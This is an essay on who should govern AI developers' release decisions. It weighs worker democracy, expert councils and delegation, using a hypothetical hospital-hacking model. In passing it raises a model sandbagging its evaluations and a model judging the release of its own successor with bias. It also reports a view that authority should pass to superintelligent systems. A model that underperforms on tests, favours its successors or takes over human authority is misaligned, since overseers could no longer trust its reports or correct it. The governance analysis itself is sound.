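The contrast is weaker still for the leading AI developers. The non-profit board that dismissed Sam Altman was supposed to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and people can disagree about what that requires as deeply as they disagree about politics. Staff at Google DeepMind who oppose its military contracts are disputing the company's goals rather than how to reach them. If a company's real goal is profit, as a sceptic might say, then its goal is not the public's safety, and that gives the public no reason to leave safety decisions to it.

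### Competition

Jeffrey Moriarty thinks managers need wide powers because firms cease to exist much more often than states do. González-Ricoy replies that workers could give such powers to managers they elect, and that governments face emergencies too. He also doubts that democracy makes firms less efficient. González-Ricoy and Magaña cite a research review which found that worker directors had either no effect on productivity and firms' survival or a slightly positive but statistically insignificant one, though workers seldom controlled the boards they sat on.

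González-Ricoy's colleague Andrew Williams suggested to him a deeper difference between states and firms. Competition between firms may be good, because the failure of a badly run company makes room for a better one, whereas the collapse of a state is a catastrophe. This is a serious point about businesses like bakeries, but it assumes that a company's mistakes mostly hurt the company. In the release case, the developer that spends least on safeguards may get to market first and win the customers, while hospitals suffer the harm. Competition then rewards the wrong decision, and the developer's need to keep up with its rivals is a reason to give control to someone who isn't competing.

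The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, writing for the Berlin journalism centre Publix, describes a common belief that big technology companies should decide alone when to deploy AI, because only they have the knowledge, resources and speed to beat undemocratic foreign competitors. Zimmermann rejects this belief and wants more direct democratic control. The belief also fits poorly with the claim, made by critics of the parallel-case argument, that firms are unlike states. If releasing a model is a matter of national defence, it is the kind of decision that democracies leave to elected governments.

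### A democratic state above the firm

Workers and patients can already vote for the politicians who make the laws that companies must obey, so perhaps they do not need a second vote inside the company.

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes a related case against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that doing so would meet no real need for legitimacy, would duplicate existing institutions, and would use a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. He also thinks broad participation would create its own moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

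Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, explain two of Himmelreich's objections in more detail. The first is that AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the power in question. The second is that the most disadvantaged people often lack the time, money and connections to take part. This is a real difficulty for any plan that relies on volunteers, but a panel chosen by lot and paid for its time would reduce it.

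Wielinga and Buijsman reply to the first point that social media networks and search engines have their enormous reach only because of their algorithms. They add that elected politicians do not always control even the government's own AI, since civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced it on their own authority. The model in the release case fits Himmelreich's description even less well, because its developer created a power that no existing institution had, the power to break into hospital networks on behalf of anyone who asked.

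González-Ricoy has a different answer to the claim that a national vote is enough. He compares firms to towns run by unelected officials in a country that elects its national government. National laws limit these officials but leave them many decisions, so residents still have good reason to want to elect them. Managers have the same kind of discretion within the law. In *Little Republics*, he considers the further point that a state's authority is final, while a corporation gets its powers from the state, and concludes that this does not free managers from answering to the people they command.

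The town example works well for employees, who take orders from managers every day. The patients are more like people downstream who drink from a river the town pollutes. A national law against pollution would be a simpler remedy than letting them vote in the town's elections, and it would protect them even if the townspeople outnumbered them.

So it matters a great deal to patients whether the state controls releases. At present the state leaves much of that control to the companies, as with California's safety law. The EU's AI Act relies partly on technical standards, voluntary codes and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI systems under supervision. *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* finds that these mechanisms depend on experts and are not democratic in themselves. How democratic they become depends on whether the public can take part and hold someone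 to account. This does not refute Himmelreich, who wants better democratic government rather than less of it. But it means that developers cannot yet defend their freedom to decide by saying they answer to voters.

### Who belongs to the firm's electorate

If lack of expertise does not disqualify workers, it does not disqualify patients, customers or anyone else, and a firm cannot give them all a vote. The parallel-case argument removes lack of expertise as a reason to exclude people, but showing who should govern requires a further reason.

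González-Ricoy and Magaña argue that the purpose of democracy in a firm is to prevent the company from misusing its power without making it inefficient. They use this purpose to test two principles about who should have a vote.

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision substantially affects. In firms, it would give competitors a vote in each other's decisions, which would ruin the competition that keeps prices down. It also counts people who have suffered no wrong. If the person you hoped to marry marries someone else, the wedding affects you deeply, but you have no right to a say in it. González-Ricoy and Magaña therefore consider a narrower version that counts only people whom a decision affects in an objectionable way. This version would exclude a rival that loses sales to a better model but include a patient whose hospital is shut down by an attacker.

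They think even the narrower version misses the difference between being affected by a firm's decisions and having to obey them. When a carelessly run waste incinerator releases toxic fumes, its employees and neighbours may breathe the same air, but only the employees also have to do what the company tells them for half their waking hours. The all-subjected principle gives a say to the people who must obey a firm's decisions. This includes nearly all employees, even those who could easily leave. It also includes people who work under a company's orders but whom the company classifies as self-employed. They make up about a third of the self-employed in the EU.

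Data workers who follow a developer's instructions would have a good claim to a vote under this principle. If an outsourcing firm gives the orders, it is less clear which company owes them that vote. Even if the outsourcing firm does, its board would have no say over whether the developer releases a model.

González-Ricoy and Magaña mostly recommend regulation to protect the incinerator's neighbours. Pollution rules and product safety laws often protect outsiders better than board seats would. Representing more interests on a board also makes it harder for members to agree, and easier for managers who fail one group to say they were serving another. Outsiders could still sit on advisory committees.

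The release case shows why the parallel between states and firms supports only limited control by workers. González-Ricoy accepted in his earlier article that a company's effects on outsiders, however large, do not support democracy among its workers. They would support a say for everyone affected, just as a state's effects abroad would support a say for foreigners. Staff who voted to release the model would be deciding how much danger other people should face, and working for the developer gives them no special right to decide that. They have a much stronger claim to a say over their own work, which might include a right to refuse to remove a safeguard.

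The public has a better claim to decide how much danger to accept. Mayer argues similarly about public services and nationalised firms. Police officers do not elect their chiefs, because policing belongs to the whole community, and officers share in choosing its leaders only as citizens. If controlling dangerous AI is a public matter in the same way, El-Sayed's plan for a publicly chosen majority on the board is closer to how policing is governed than a chamber elected by the workforce. Ferreras can still defend such a chamber by arguing that workers notice problems early, but that defence depends on results and would fail if the chamber made releases more dangerous.

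A regulator with the power to stop a release could protect patients without the public having seats on the board. Pollution and faulty products, the examples González-Ricoy and Magaña use, are easier to regulate than advanced AI because inspectors can measure most of the harm and already know what to look for. An AI regulator has to judge a model before anyone has used it, and the developer knows the model first. Public directors would see the company's papers earlier than a regulator normally would. But an agency with a legal right to enter the company and test its unfinished models could learn as much, and its staff would understand more of what they saw. The case for public directors is strongest where the law does not give a regulator that access.

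### What democracies keep away from elections

Citizens do not vote on interest rates, and in most democracies they do not elect the judges of the constitutional court. If that is compatible with democracy in the state, a democratic firm can also protect some decisions from its electorate. Moriarty thinks it would be as unwise to let employees elect their firm's chief financial officer as to let citizens elect the chair of the US Federal Reserve.

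González-Ricoy accepts this but does not conclude that firms must do it. The parallel shows only that the limits of democracy are as open to debate in firms as in states. He quotes the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that how a democracy divides power is partly "a matter of circumstance and convenience".

This seems a sensible way for an AI developer to treat much of the technical work. Candidates for head of testing should not have to campaign for votes, especially among colleagues who would profit from a quick release. No board should vote on whether a model broke into a simulated network.

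A defender of the expertise objection could go further and argue that the release decision itself should be insulated from politics, as interest rate decisions are. The comparison with central banks allows for that too, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the company's executives. Central banks are independent because a legislature gave them a task and the independence to carry it out, and the legislature can change that law. AI executives have no such mandate. Some public authority would have to create the insulated body, though how that body should answer to the public is a separate problem.

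Expertise is only part of the reason for insulating central banks from politics. A government facing an election may want low interest rates even if prices rise afterwards, so many countries leave the decision to an independent central bank. At an AI developer, executives, shareholders and employees with shares may all be tempted to release a model too early. By the same reasoning, they should not decide when to release it, however much they know about it.

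Moreover, democracies insulate only some difficult decisions from politics. Independent statisticians measure unemployment, but elected politicians decide how much to spend on reducing it. Politicians also decide whether to go to war, which requires at least as much expert advice as setting an interest rate. In the release case, counting the attacks that get past the safeguards is like measuring unemployment, while deciding how much danger hospitals should accept in return for better software is more like deciding how much to spend on reducing it.

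## Proposals to give more power to the more competent

An epistocracy distributes political power according to knowledge or competence. A country can hold elections and still be an epistocracy if it gives better-informed citizens more influence over the result. In *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, Vandamme (2019) describes two ways such a system may depart from democracy: people lack an equal say in choosing their rulers, or the rulers do not answer to the whole population.

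Guardianship goes further than epistocracy, because the governed cannot take the power back. A country that gave graduates two votes each and repealed the law ten years later would have been an epistocracy for those ten years, but never a guardianship. Expert advice doesn't go as far as epistocracy. As Jeffrey points out in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, when scientists recommend a rule and a legislature adopts it, the legislature's vote makes the rule binding. Scientists have epistocratic power only if their own decision binds people.

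For an AI developer, epistocracy could be a compromise. Workers or the public would share control, but people who understood the models would have more of it.

### Examinations and extra votes

The simplest scheme lets people vote only if they pass an examination. Worker and public directors at an AI developer might have to pass one on evaluations and computer security before voting on a release. This could exclude a director who thinks a safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten will keep out a determined attacker, but it would not exclude an engineer whose shares will rise in value if the model goes on sale.

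In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving most adults a vote and the better educated more than one. He took occupation as a rough sign of intelligence, so a foreman or an employer would have more votes than a labourer. Anyone could also earn extra votes by examination. Mill added that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else combined.

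A hypothetical board of three specialists and six lay directors illustrates what extra votes can achieve. The board votes on whether the safeguards will hold. Each lay director has a 60 percent chance of being right, and all nine members' errors are independent. The table shows how often the board is right, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| Voting rule | Each specialist is right 80% of the time | Each specialist is right 70% of the time |
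|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 86% | 80% |
| Two votes per specialist | 89% | 81% |
| Three votes per specialist | 90% | 81% |
| Only specialists vote | 90% | 78% |

Giving specialists extra votes helps when they are accurate. But if a financial interest lowers their accuracy to 70 percent, excluding the lay directors is the worst of the four rules, because it discards six opinions that are each more likely to be right than wrong. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that, if errors are independent and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). By this formula, a specialist who is right 80 percent of the time should count for about 3.4 times as much as a lay director who is right 60 percent of the time. Mill's limit would rule out giving each specialist even three votes, since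 the specialists would then hold nine of the fifteen.

To use the formula, a company would have to know how often each director is right, and nobody has a record of this for rare disasters. The directors would also rely on the same test report, so their mistakes would not be independent.

Jason Brennan has also considered letting citizens vote only on values while experts choose the policies. In *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy*, Van Bouwel objects that a goal such as protecting the environment is too vague to guide anyone, and that people often work out what they want by looking at the available means. A vote to "protect hospitals", for example, would not settle whether to release an AI model. Van Bouwel concludes that citizens must help to discuss both goals and means. Brennan accepts that the two are hard to separate, but concludes that most citizens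 know too little to discuss either.

### A council with a veto

Brennan's epistocratic council would leave elections and universal suffrage in place. Anyone could join by passing a rigorous examination, and the council could veto laws but not make them. All citizens would have an equal vote on which competences the examination should cover, but they would not choose the members, because Brennan thinks it is easier to say what makes a person competent than to pick out the competent people. Candidates would also need less money and charm than they do in an election. Vandamme considers the council one of democracy's strongest and most plausible competitors.

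At an AI developer, such a council could veto a release that the board had approved. This would protect the hospitals from a lay majority that misread the test results and from executives who rushed the release. After a veto, the board could propose selling only to vetted customers. But the company would have to bar the council from vetoing orders to pause a dangerous training run.

Brennan compares the council to courts that strike down laws, and argues that anyone who accepts the courts' power should accept the council's. Vandamme replies that judges must justify their rulings by a constitution that others wrote and revised, and that they claim expertise in that law rather than greater general wisdom. Council members could defend any view by saying they know better. A developer could reduce this difference by tying the council to a written standard, such as a maximum share of attacks that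 may get past the safeguards. Few companies have published such a standard, so the council would currently have little to apply.

### Specialised institutions

Jeffrey defends a narrower scheme, "limited epistocracy", which gives power to institutions with expertise in a subject that is not mainly political, such as public health or climate science. The scheme avoids the dispute over who is politically wise, because doctors and climate scientists already have standards for judging one another. Jeffrey's institutions would know things that outsiders could not work out even if they had the research. The institutions would issue orders that the police and courts enforce, and their authority to do so would come from their expertise, not from elected officials.

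Few existing bodies fit that description. The European Chemicals Agency bans products, but it gets its authority from elected politicians. Jeffrey suggests the World Trade Organization, but that example is unconvincing because governments gave it its powers by treaty and can leave. A better example is Jeffrey's imagined merger of the US federal disaster agency with the National Weather Service, in which the forecasters' own finding would activate the disaster agency's full powers. Currently, a president or governor has to declare an emergency first, and after Hurricane Katrina critics blamed local leaders for declaring one too slowly.

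An AI version might be a body like AISI with the power to stop releases, whose leaders are chosen by other security specialists rather than by ministers. If a model broke into a hardened test network, the body would automatically gain authority over its release. This trigger would act quickly, and a company would find it hard to argue against. The arrangement would work best for cyberattacks, where specialists can check each other's results, and much less well for catastrophic risk, where there is no agreed way to tell who judges well.

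Jeffrey worries that people who have to both believe and obey an institution will have no room for their own judgement. She would require every order to offer real alternatives, so that people with different values can comply without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Liberia, some people refused to follow health measures that conflicted with their burial practices. An order to evacuate or pay a fine would not have satisfied Jeffrey's rule, because some people with religious reasons to stay could not have paid.

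In the release case, the body might let the developer choose between selling only to vetted hospitals and improving the safeguards until they stop 99 attacks in 100. This would give the developer a real choice but not the patients, because the order is not addressed to them, so each option would have to be safe enough for them. Deciding what is safe enough is partly a value judgement, and Jeffrey accepts that scientific experts have no special authority over such judgements.

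### Who writes the test, and who passes it

People who understand a subject can fail a badly designed examination. Van Bouwel describes a review by Dekker and Kuchar of two surveys, one German and one American, that seemed to show widespread ignorance of economics. Many of the questions tested textbook definitions or were very abstract, and some answers marked wrong were "practically right even if theoretically 'wrong'". An examination for AI directors could easily have the same flaw. A hospital technician might fail for not knowing how reinforcement learning works, while an engineer might pass without knowing that hospitals often postpone software repairs.

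Brennan's proposal to let all citizens choose the criteria for competence partly answers this. The public could insist that the test include questions about hospitals, but someone would still have to write them and mark the answers. If that person worked for the developer, the company would be choosing who supervises it.

People who pass a competence test also have a reason to keep it hard for everyone else. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* recalls an argument from the United States after the abolition of slavery. Critics of educational requirements for voting warned that a state could adopt one and then not educate formerly enslaved people, so that existing barriers would be enough to keep them from voting. AI developers are in a similar position because they control access to their unreleased models, and people learn to evaluate models largely by working with them.

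Examinations would probably also favour groups that are already well off. In the United States, Black and Hispanic people score lower on average than non-Hispanic white people on surveys of political knowledge, and women score lower than men, partly because of unequal access to schooling and other sources of information. David Estlund worries that educated people may share a hidden bias, and this worry is stronger when they are selected by a test. Jeffrey reports that white men made up 51 percent of the American science and engineering workforce in 2013 and Black women 2 percent.

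Brennan suggests correcting the votes statistically for race, income and sex. This may help with measurable differences, but it cannot supply what an absent group would have said in the discussion. Jeffrey replies that a specialised institution affects only one subject, which limits the damage a bias can do, and that real alternatives protect minorities. This reply is weaker for AI, because one decision to release a model can affect people in every country.

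### Power without elections

An examination can test what people know but not whether they will be fair. Vandamme points out that candidates can fake impartiality and that people's behavior depends heavily on their circumstances. He expects an epistocratic council to govern badly. Some members would knowingly serve themselves, because the public could not remove them and lobbyists would court them. Others would mean well but misunderstand lives unlike their own, and without elections they would have less reason to listen to the public.

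Brennan answers that a large council would dilute each member's power, and that people whose vote hardly matters tend to vote for what they think is the common good. Vandamme accepts much of this, but replies that people's idea of the common good depends on their position in society. A council of 500 security specialists might sincerely believe that hospitals can install a repair within a week, because the specialists' own employers can.

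The council could answer to an elected body, but Vandamme thinks it would then lose much of the independence that was its main advantage. He would accept a council that only studied laws and made recommendations, since people reason more carefully and attract fewer lobbyists when they have less power. His argument is about excluding groups, and he concedes that excluding a handful of individuals would probably not make decisions worse.

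It is less clear how much elections would improve on a council that decides on AI releases. Few people would vote based on how a candidate judged a cyberattack evaluation, so an elected director could misjudge one and still be reelected. The threat of removal would matter more after a visible disaster, but by then people would already have been harmed.

### Evidence on diversity

Van Bouwel argues that excluding people also makes groups think less well. He relies on the management scholar Katherine Phillips, who found that when members of a group differ visibly, they expect disagreement, so they explain their views more fully and check one another's information more carefully. In uniform groups, people assume that everyone knows the same things and tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

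This evidence comes mostly from business and management, and Van Bouwel acknowledges that there is little on diversity in science. The evidence also does not show that everyone needs an equal vote. An epistocrat could fill a council with people from many backgrounds who had all passed the examination. Van Bouwel's best reply is that the examination makes people more alike by requiring them all to know the same things.

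In one of his cases, laypeople direct the experts, which is the reverse of epistocracy. Scientists told the parents of French children with muscular dystrophy that little could be done until researchers understood its causes. The parents founded an association run by a board of parents, with a council of scientists to advise it. The board sets the direction of research and decides when to move from basic science to applications, even if some uncertainty remains. Its members knew that a child's life could be made longer and easier even without a cure, a goal the scientists had not treated as a priority.

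A similar board for the release case might include patients and hospital staff, who know what a week without computers does to a ward. They could say a lot about how bad an attack would be, but less about whether the model was sandbagging. Van Bouwel's cases are also ones where the outsiders turned out to be useful, and he does not count the times they were wrong.

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

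Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, looks a lot like a council of the competent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and expert in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neither the public nor the staff elects them. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

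Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October, when a fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. All four are highly accomplished, but none has made a career mainly in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

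That may be the right choice for people whose job is to pick directors, but it means their technical knowledge has little bearing on any particular release. In the release case, Anthropic's executives would normally decide and the board would learn of it afterwards, so the trustees' main remedy would be to replace directors once the model was on sale.

Under the filing, the founders' power comes instead from a single share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public shareholders have the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained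 in the founders' company for 90 days.

Ownership does not explain this arrangement. The founders' share gives no right to profits, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake without losing a say over it. Amazon and Google hold shares with full economic rights but almost no votes.

The founders know a great deal about AI, but they hold this power because they founded the company. A founder who stopped following the research would keep a say in the controlling vote, while a better researcher who joined last year could never get one. The rule for ending the arrangement also depends on the number of founders, not on what they know. The trustees, by contrast, hold their power at least partly because of their expertise.

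Founders' control might still make releases safer, for instance by protecting the company from shareholders who want quick sales. But this argument relies on the founders' independence rather than their competence, and it is weaker because two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company.

### Choosing the values in an AI system

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for developers to decide what a model should refuse to do. Under an epistocratic approach, they defer to ethical theories or to experts in ethics, while under a democratic approach they ask the people whom the system will affect. Neither approach specifies how engineers train the model, so a company that collects thousands of ratings from ordinary people has not necessarily chosen the model's values democratically.

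Steingrüber and Baum argue that if anyone could prove which values were right, the proof would justify building those values into AI. Reasonable people disagree too deeply for that, so a fair vote might be a way to decide instead. But defenders of democracy can't easily claim that a vote also finds the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a right answer exists, and it could also support a vote among experts only.

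Another argument for democratic control is that experts would coerce users by imposing values on them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that if an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its owner, this is not coercion as long as the owner can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. It becomes coercion if everyone has to shop through that one assistant. Experts could therefore avoid the problem by making sure people can choose among several systems with different values.

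Letting users choose among models protects them from other people's values on questions such as eating meat, but it does not work for cyberattacks. If one model refuses to attack hospitals and another does not, the attacker will use the second, so protecting patients requires every widely available model to refuse.

In a democratic approach, somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote on them, and people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a model. Experts can use methods designed for moral uncertainty. One is to give each ethical theory a probability, score each option under every theory, and pick the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. But experts may disagree about the probabilities as much as about the theories.

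Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and they favour mixtures. For example, the public could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add any the public had missed or veto particular ones. In the release case, patients might say that an attack on a hospital is worse than one on a shop, and security specialists might add that a hospital's own staff sometimes need to attack its network to test it. The mixture is sensible, but it still needs a rule for what happens when the public and the experts disagree. Steingrüber and Baum leave the question of how best to combine the two approaches to later research.

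### AI systems as the most competent

If greater competence gives people a claim to authority, it would seem to give AI systems one too. In the contest that Wilson analysed, the best AI systems already did about as well as professional forecasters. If a future model also designed more informative safety tests than a developer's best specialists and interpreted the results more accurately, it would seem to have a stronger claim to authority over safety decisions than they do.

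By an epistocrat's reasoning, such a model would have a strong claim to decide the technical questions in a release. Current models may not be that capable yet. In the TASTE study, the best model was worse than people at predicting which safety proposals an expert would prefer. But an epistocrat who relies on that gap has to accept that AI systems will have a claim to authority once it closes.

The difficulty is especially clear on Jeffrey's account of expertise, in which institutions have knowledge that outsiders could not work out for themselves and that no single member may fully understand. A sufficiently capable AI system would fit that description at least as well as a committee of scientists, and it could pass almost any written examination.

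An epistocrat can reply that competence includes trustworthiness, and that nobody can yet verify an AI system's motives, which is a good reason not to give such systems authority now. A model might also be biased if asked whether to release its own successor, and Anthropic's models already do much of the work on the next ones. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But the reply depends on the current limits of safety research, and it could one day fail if researchers develop better methods.

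AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

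Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei favoured leaving "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Without naming Anthropic, Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

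Amodei replied that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest" he did (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes handing government over to AI but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

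Those remarks are compatible with his reply if "safety-critical cases" means tasks such as driving. Researchers can count accidents per mile for human and automated drivers, but a release decision involves the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, for which they have no such figures. In the release case, an AI system might reasonably take over much of the testing, where specialists can check its results. Deciding how much danger the hospitals should accept is closer to governing, which Amodei says he would not hand over.

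Amodei would keep government in human hands because he thinks society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. An epistocrat who wants to exclude even a trustworthy and more competent AI system needs a reason of this kind, such as that only members of a society may rule it, or that people are entitled to govern themselves even if a machine would do it better. But the patients and the nurse are members of that society too, and they can give the same reason for refusing to be ruled by the developer's experts.

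## Delegating technical decisions to experts under a democratic mandate

People who reject rule by experts can still hire experts. A town council with no knowledge of engineering can decide that it wants a bridge, choose an engineer, pay another engineer to check the plans, and dismiss either of them. The council delegates the engineering but keeps control of the project. If delegation also works for AI, lay and worker representatives could control safety-critical decisions without judging a cyberattack evaluation themselves.

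### Aims and means

*Expertise, policy-making and democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that citizens should keep control by choosing society's basic aims and leave questions about means to credible experts. In his account, expert knowledge also filters out policies based on false beliefs. In the release case, citizens might decide that hospitals must keep running even if software improves more slowly, and specialists would work out which safeguards achieve that.

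Citizens then need assurance that the specialists are pursuing the citizens' aims. Christiano relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps. A nurse cannot check a security researcher's work, but the head of the hospital's computer department can follow much of it and explain the important parts to the nurse. Some detail is lost each time someone passes on an explanation, and one confused or dishonest intermediary can mislead everyone who depends on them.

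The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that aims and means cannot be separated so neatly. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens should never have to defer blindly to anyone, and that laws that seem to be only means often determine what rights people have. Suppose, for example, that a seemingly technical rule to protect hospitals allows the model to be sold only to vetted customers, and that vetting requires a full-time security team, which a small rural clinic cannot afford. The clinic loses the chance to repair its software, and the specialists who wrote the rule have decided whose safety comes first, perhaps without noticing.

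Herzog (2020), in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, replies that some debates fit Christiano's account, such as those about regulating chemicals or technical devices. Deferring to a specialist in these debates is not blind, because the specialist's greater knowledge is a reason to defer. Herzog thinks the harder problems are recognising the real experts and knowing what to do when they disagree. Lafont later accepted that experts may give technical advice as long as they do not impose their values.

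Christensen and colleagues point out that people can have good reasons to trust a group's knowledge but no reason to think the group shares their political aims. For example, a patient might be sure that the developer's testers are excellent and still doubt that they care about rural clinics.

Christiano's division of labor, in which citizens or their representatives set the aims and specialists choose the means, can withstand Lafont's objection if it is provisional. Specialists would have to report any choice that makes a new group worse off, and those who set the aims could then change that choice. For example, specialists could decide for themselves how to simulate a hospital network, but they would have to refer the vetting rules back to citizens or their representatives.

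### What makes delegation democratic

A company can hire brilliant specialists and follow all their advice without answering to the public. For delegation to be democratic, a body that represents the public or the workforce needs real power over the specialists, and that takes five things:

- A stated mandate, which sets out what the specialists must achieve and what they may not decide. "Keep AI safe" is too vague to hold anyone to.
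- Appointment and removal. The democratic body chooses the specialists, or chooses the people who do, and can dismiss them for bad work.
- Published reasons that outsiders can criticise.
- Independent checking by people who have the skill and access to find mistakes, and nothing to gain from hiding them.
- The power to overrule a decision or revise the mandate, early enough to make a difference.

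Some of these conditions conflict. A minister who can dismiss a tester overnight can also pressure the tester to find what the minister wants. Christensen and colleagues recall that in spring 2020, after experts advised the British government to postpone its first coronavirus lockdown, critics accused them of paying too much attention to politicians' wishes and opinion polls. Fixed terms help because the democratic body can replace specialists who do poor work but cannot immediately punish a specialist for an unwelcome result.

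### How a layperson can judge an expert

A board that appoints specialists still has to tell good ones from bad ones. Alvin Goldman thinks novices have several kinds of evidence to go on, even if they can't follow the science. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson agrees, and argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge well enough whom to trust about climate change. The main tests they propose are an expert's credentials, track record, interests and agreement with peers.

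Anderson ranks people by their credentials, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to leading researchers on the subject itself. Climate science has established degrees and journals, which make the ranking fairly easy. Computer security has them too, but the study of how people might lose control of AI does not. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Credentials normally certify that someone has mastered an established method, which this field lacks.

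Goldman uses eclipses to explain how a layperson can check an expert's track record. Someone who can't calculate when the next eclipse will come can still look at the sky on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A prediction that a model will break into a test network can be checked in a similar way, because a second team can run the test. But a clean safety record is very little evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because a careless developer would probably get through its first 20 releases without one too.

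The test of interests is about what an expert stands to gain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

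Experts' personal ties to AI companies also matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. That may be right, but most people who have worked with unreleased models know one another, so a board that applied those rules strictly might be left with specialists who lack that experience.

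Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views somewhat independently. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence. Anderson could rely on a broad consensus about climate change, but in the TASTE study, AI safety researchers at first agreed about as often as chance would predict. Where specialists do agree about a model, they may all have read the same company test report.

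Anderson adds a test that suits AI better. She asks whether experts argue responsibly, for instance by submitting their work to review and not repeating claims that others have refuted. A director could ask the head of safety what result would change their mind about the release, then ask a critic to assess the answer. This test works without a long track record or a mature science, but only if the critic can see the evidence.

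### Banks, reactors and works councils

The Bank of England meets most of the conditions for democratic delegation. The elected government sets an inflation target, currently 2 percent, and a committee of nine sets the interest rate to achieve it. The government appoints most of the nine for fixed terms. The committee publishes its members' votes, and the governor has to write a public letter of explanation if inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point. In an emergency, ministers can take the decision back for a limited time with Parliament's approval. An AI agency would be harder to hold to account, because it could miss its target for years without anyone finding out, whereas the public learns the inflation rate every month.

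Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is a closer model because it also has to prevent rare accidents. A company needs a licence from the Office to run a reactor, and the Office's inspectors can stop dangerous work. The industry pays nearly all of the Office's costs, but the law sets the charges, and a reactor's owner cannot choose a more lenient inspector. Specialists wrote the British limits on nuclear risk, but Parliament and the public had a chance to comment. After a long public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, the inquiry's head recommended that the safety authority publish the risks it considered tolerable for this purpose, and it did so in 1988.

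German works councils have a more modest right to outside expertise that could be useful on a company's board. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the employer can't argue that the council doesn't need one. The employer pays, but the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

Spain's International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work proposes extending the right to company-funded experts to European Works Councils. Each council would have two experts a year, one on AI and another on a subject of its choice. The committee also proposes giving the council a veto over workplace AI, which it could use to act on the experts' advice.

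Worker or public directors at an AI developer could have the same right to advice, but they would need more of it than the committee proposes. The committee would have companies pay for a "reasonable number of hours", while SecureBio spent about three weeks on GPT-6.2 Astra and covered only biological risks. The adviser would also need access to the model, because an expert who can read only the company's summary can do little more than a careful layperson.

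### The European Commission's powers

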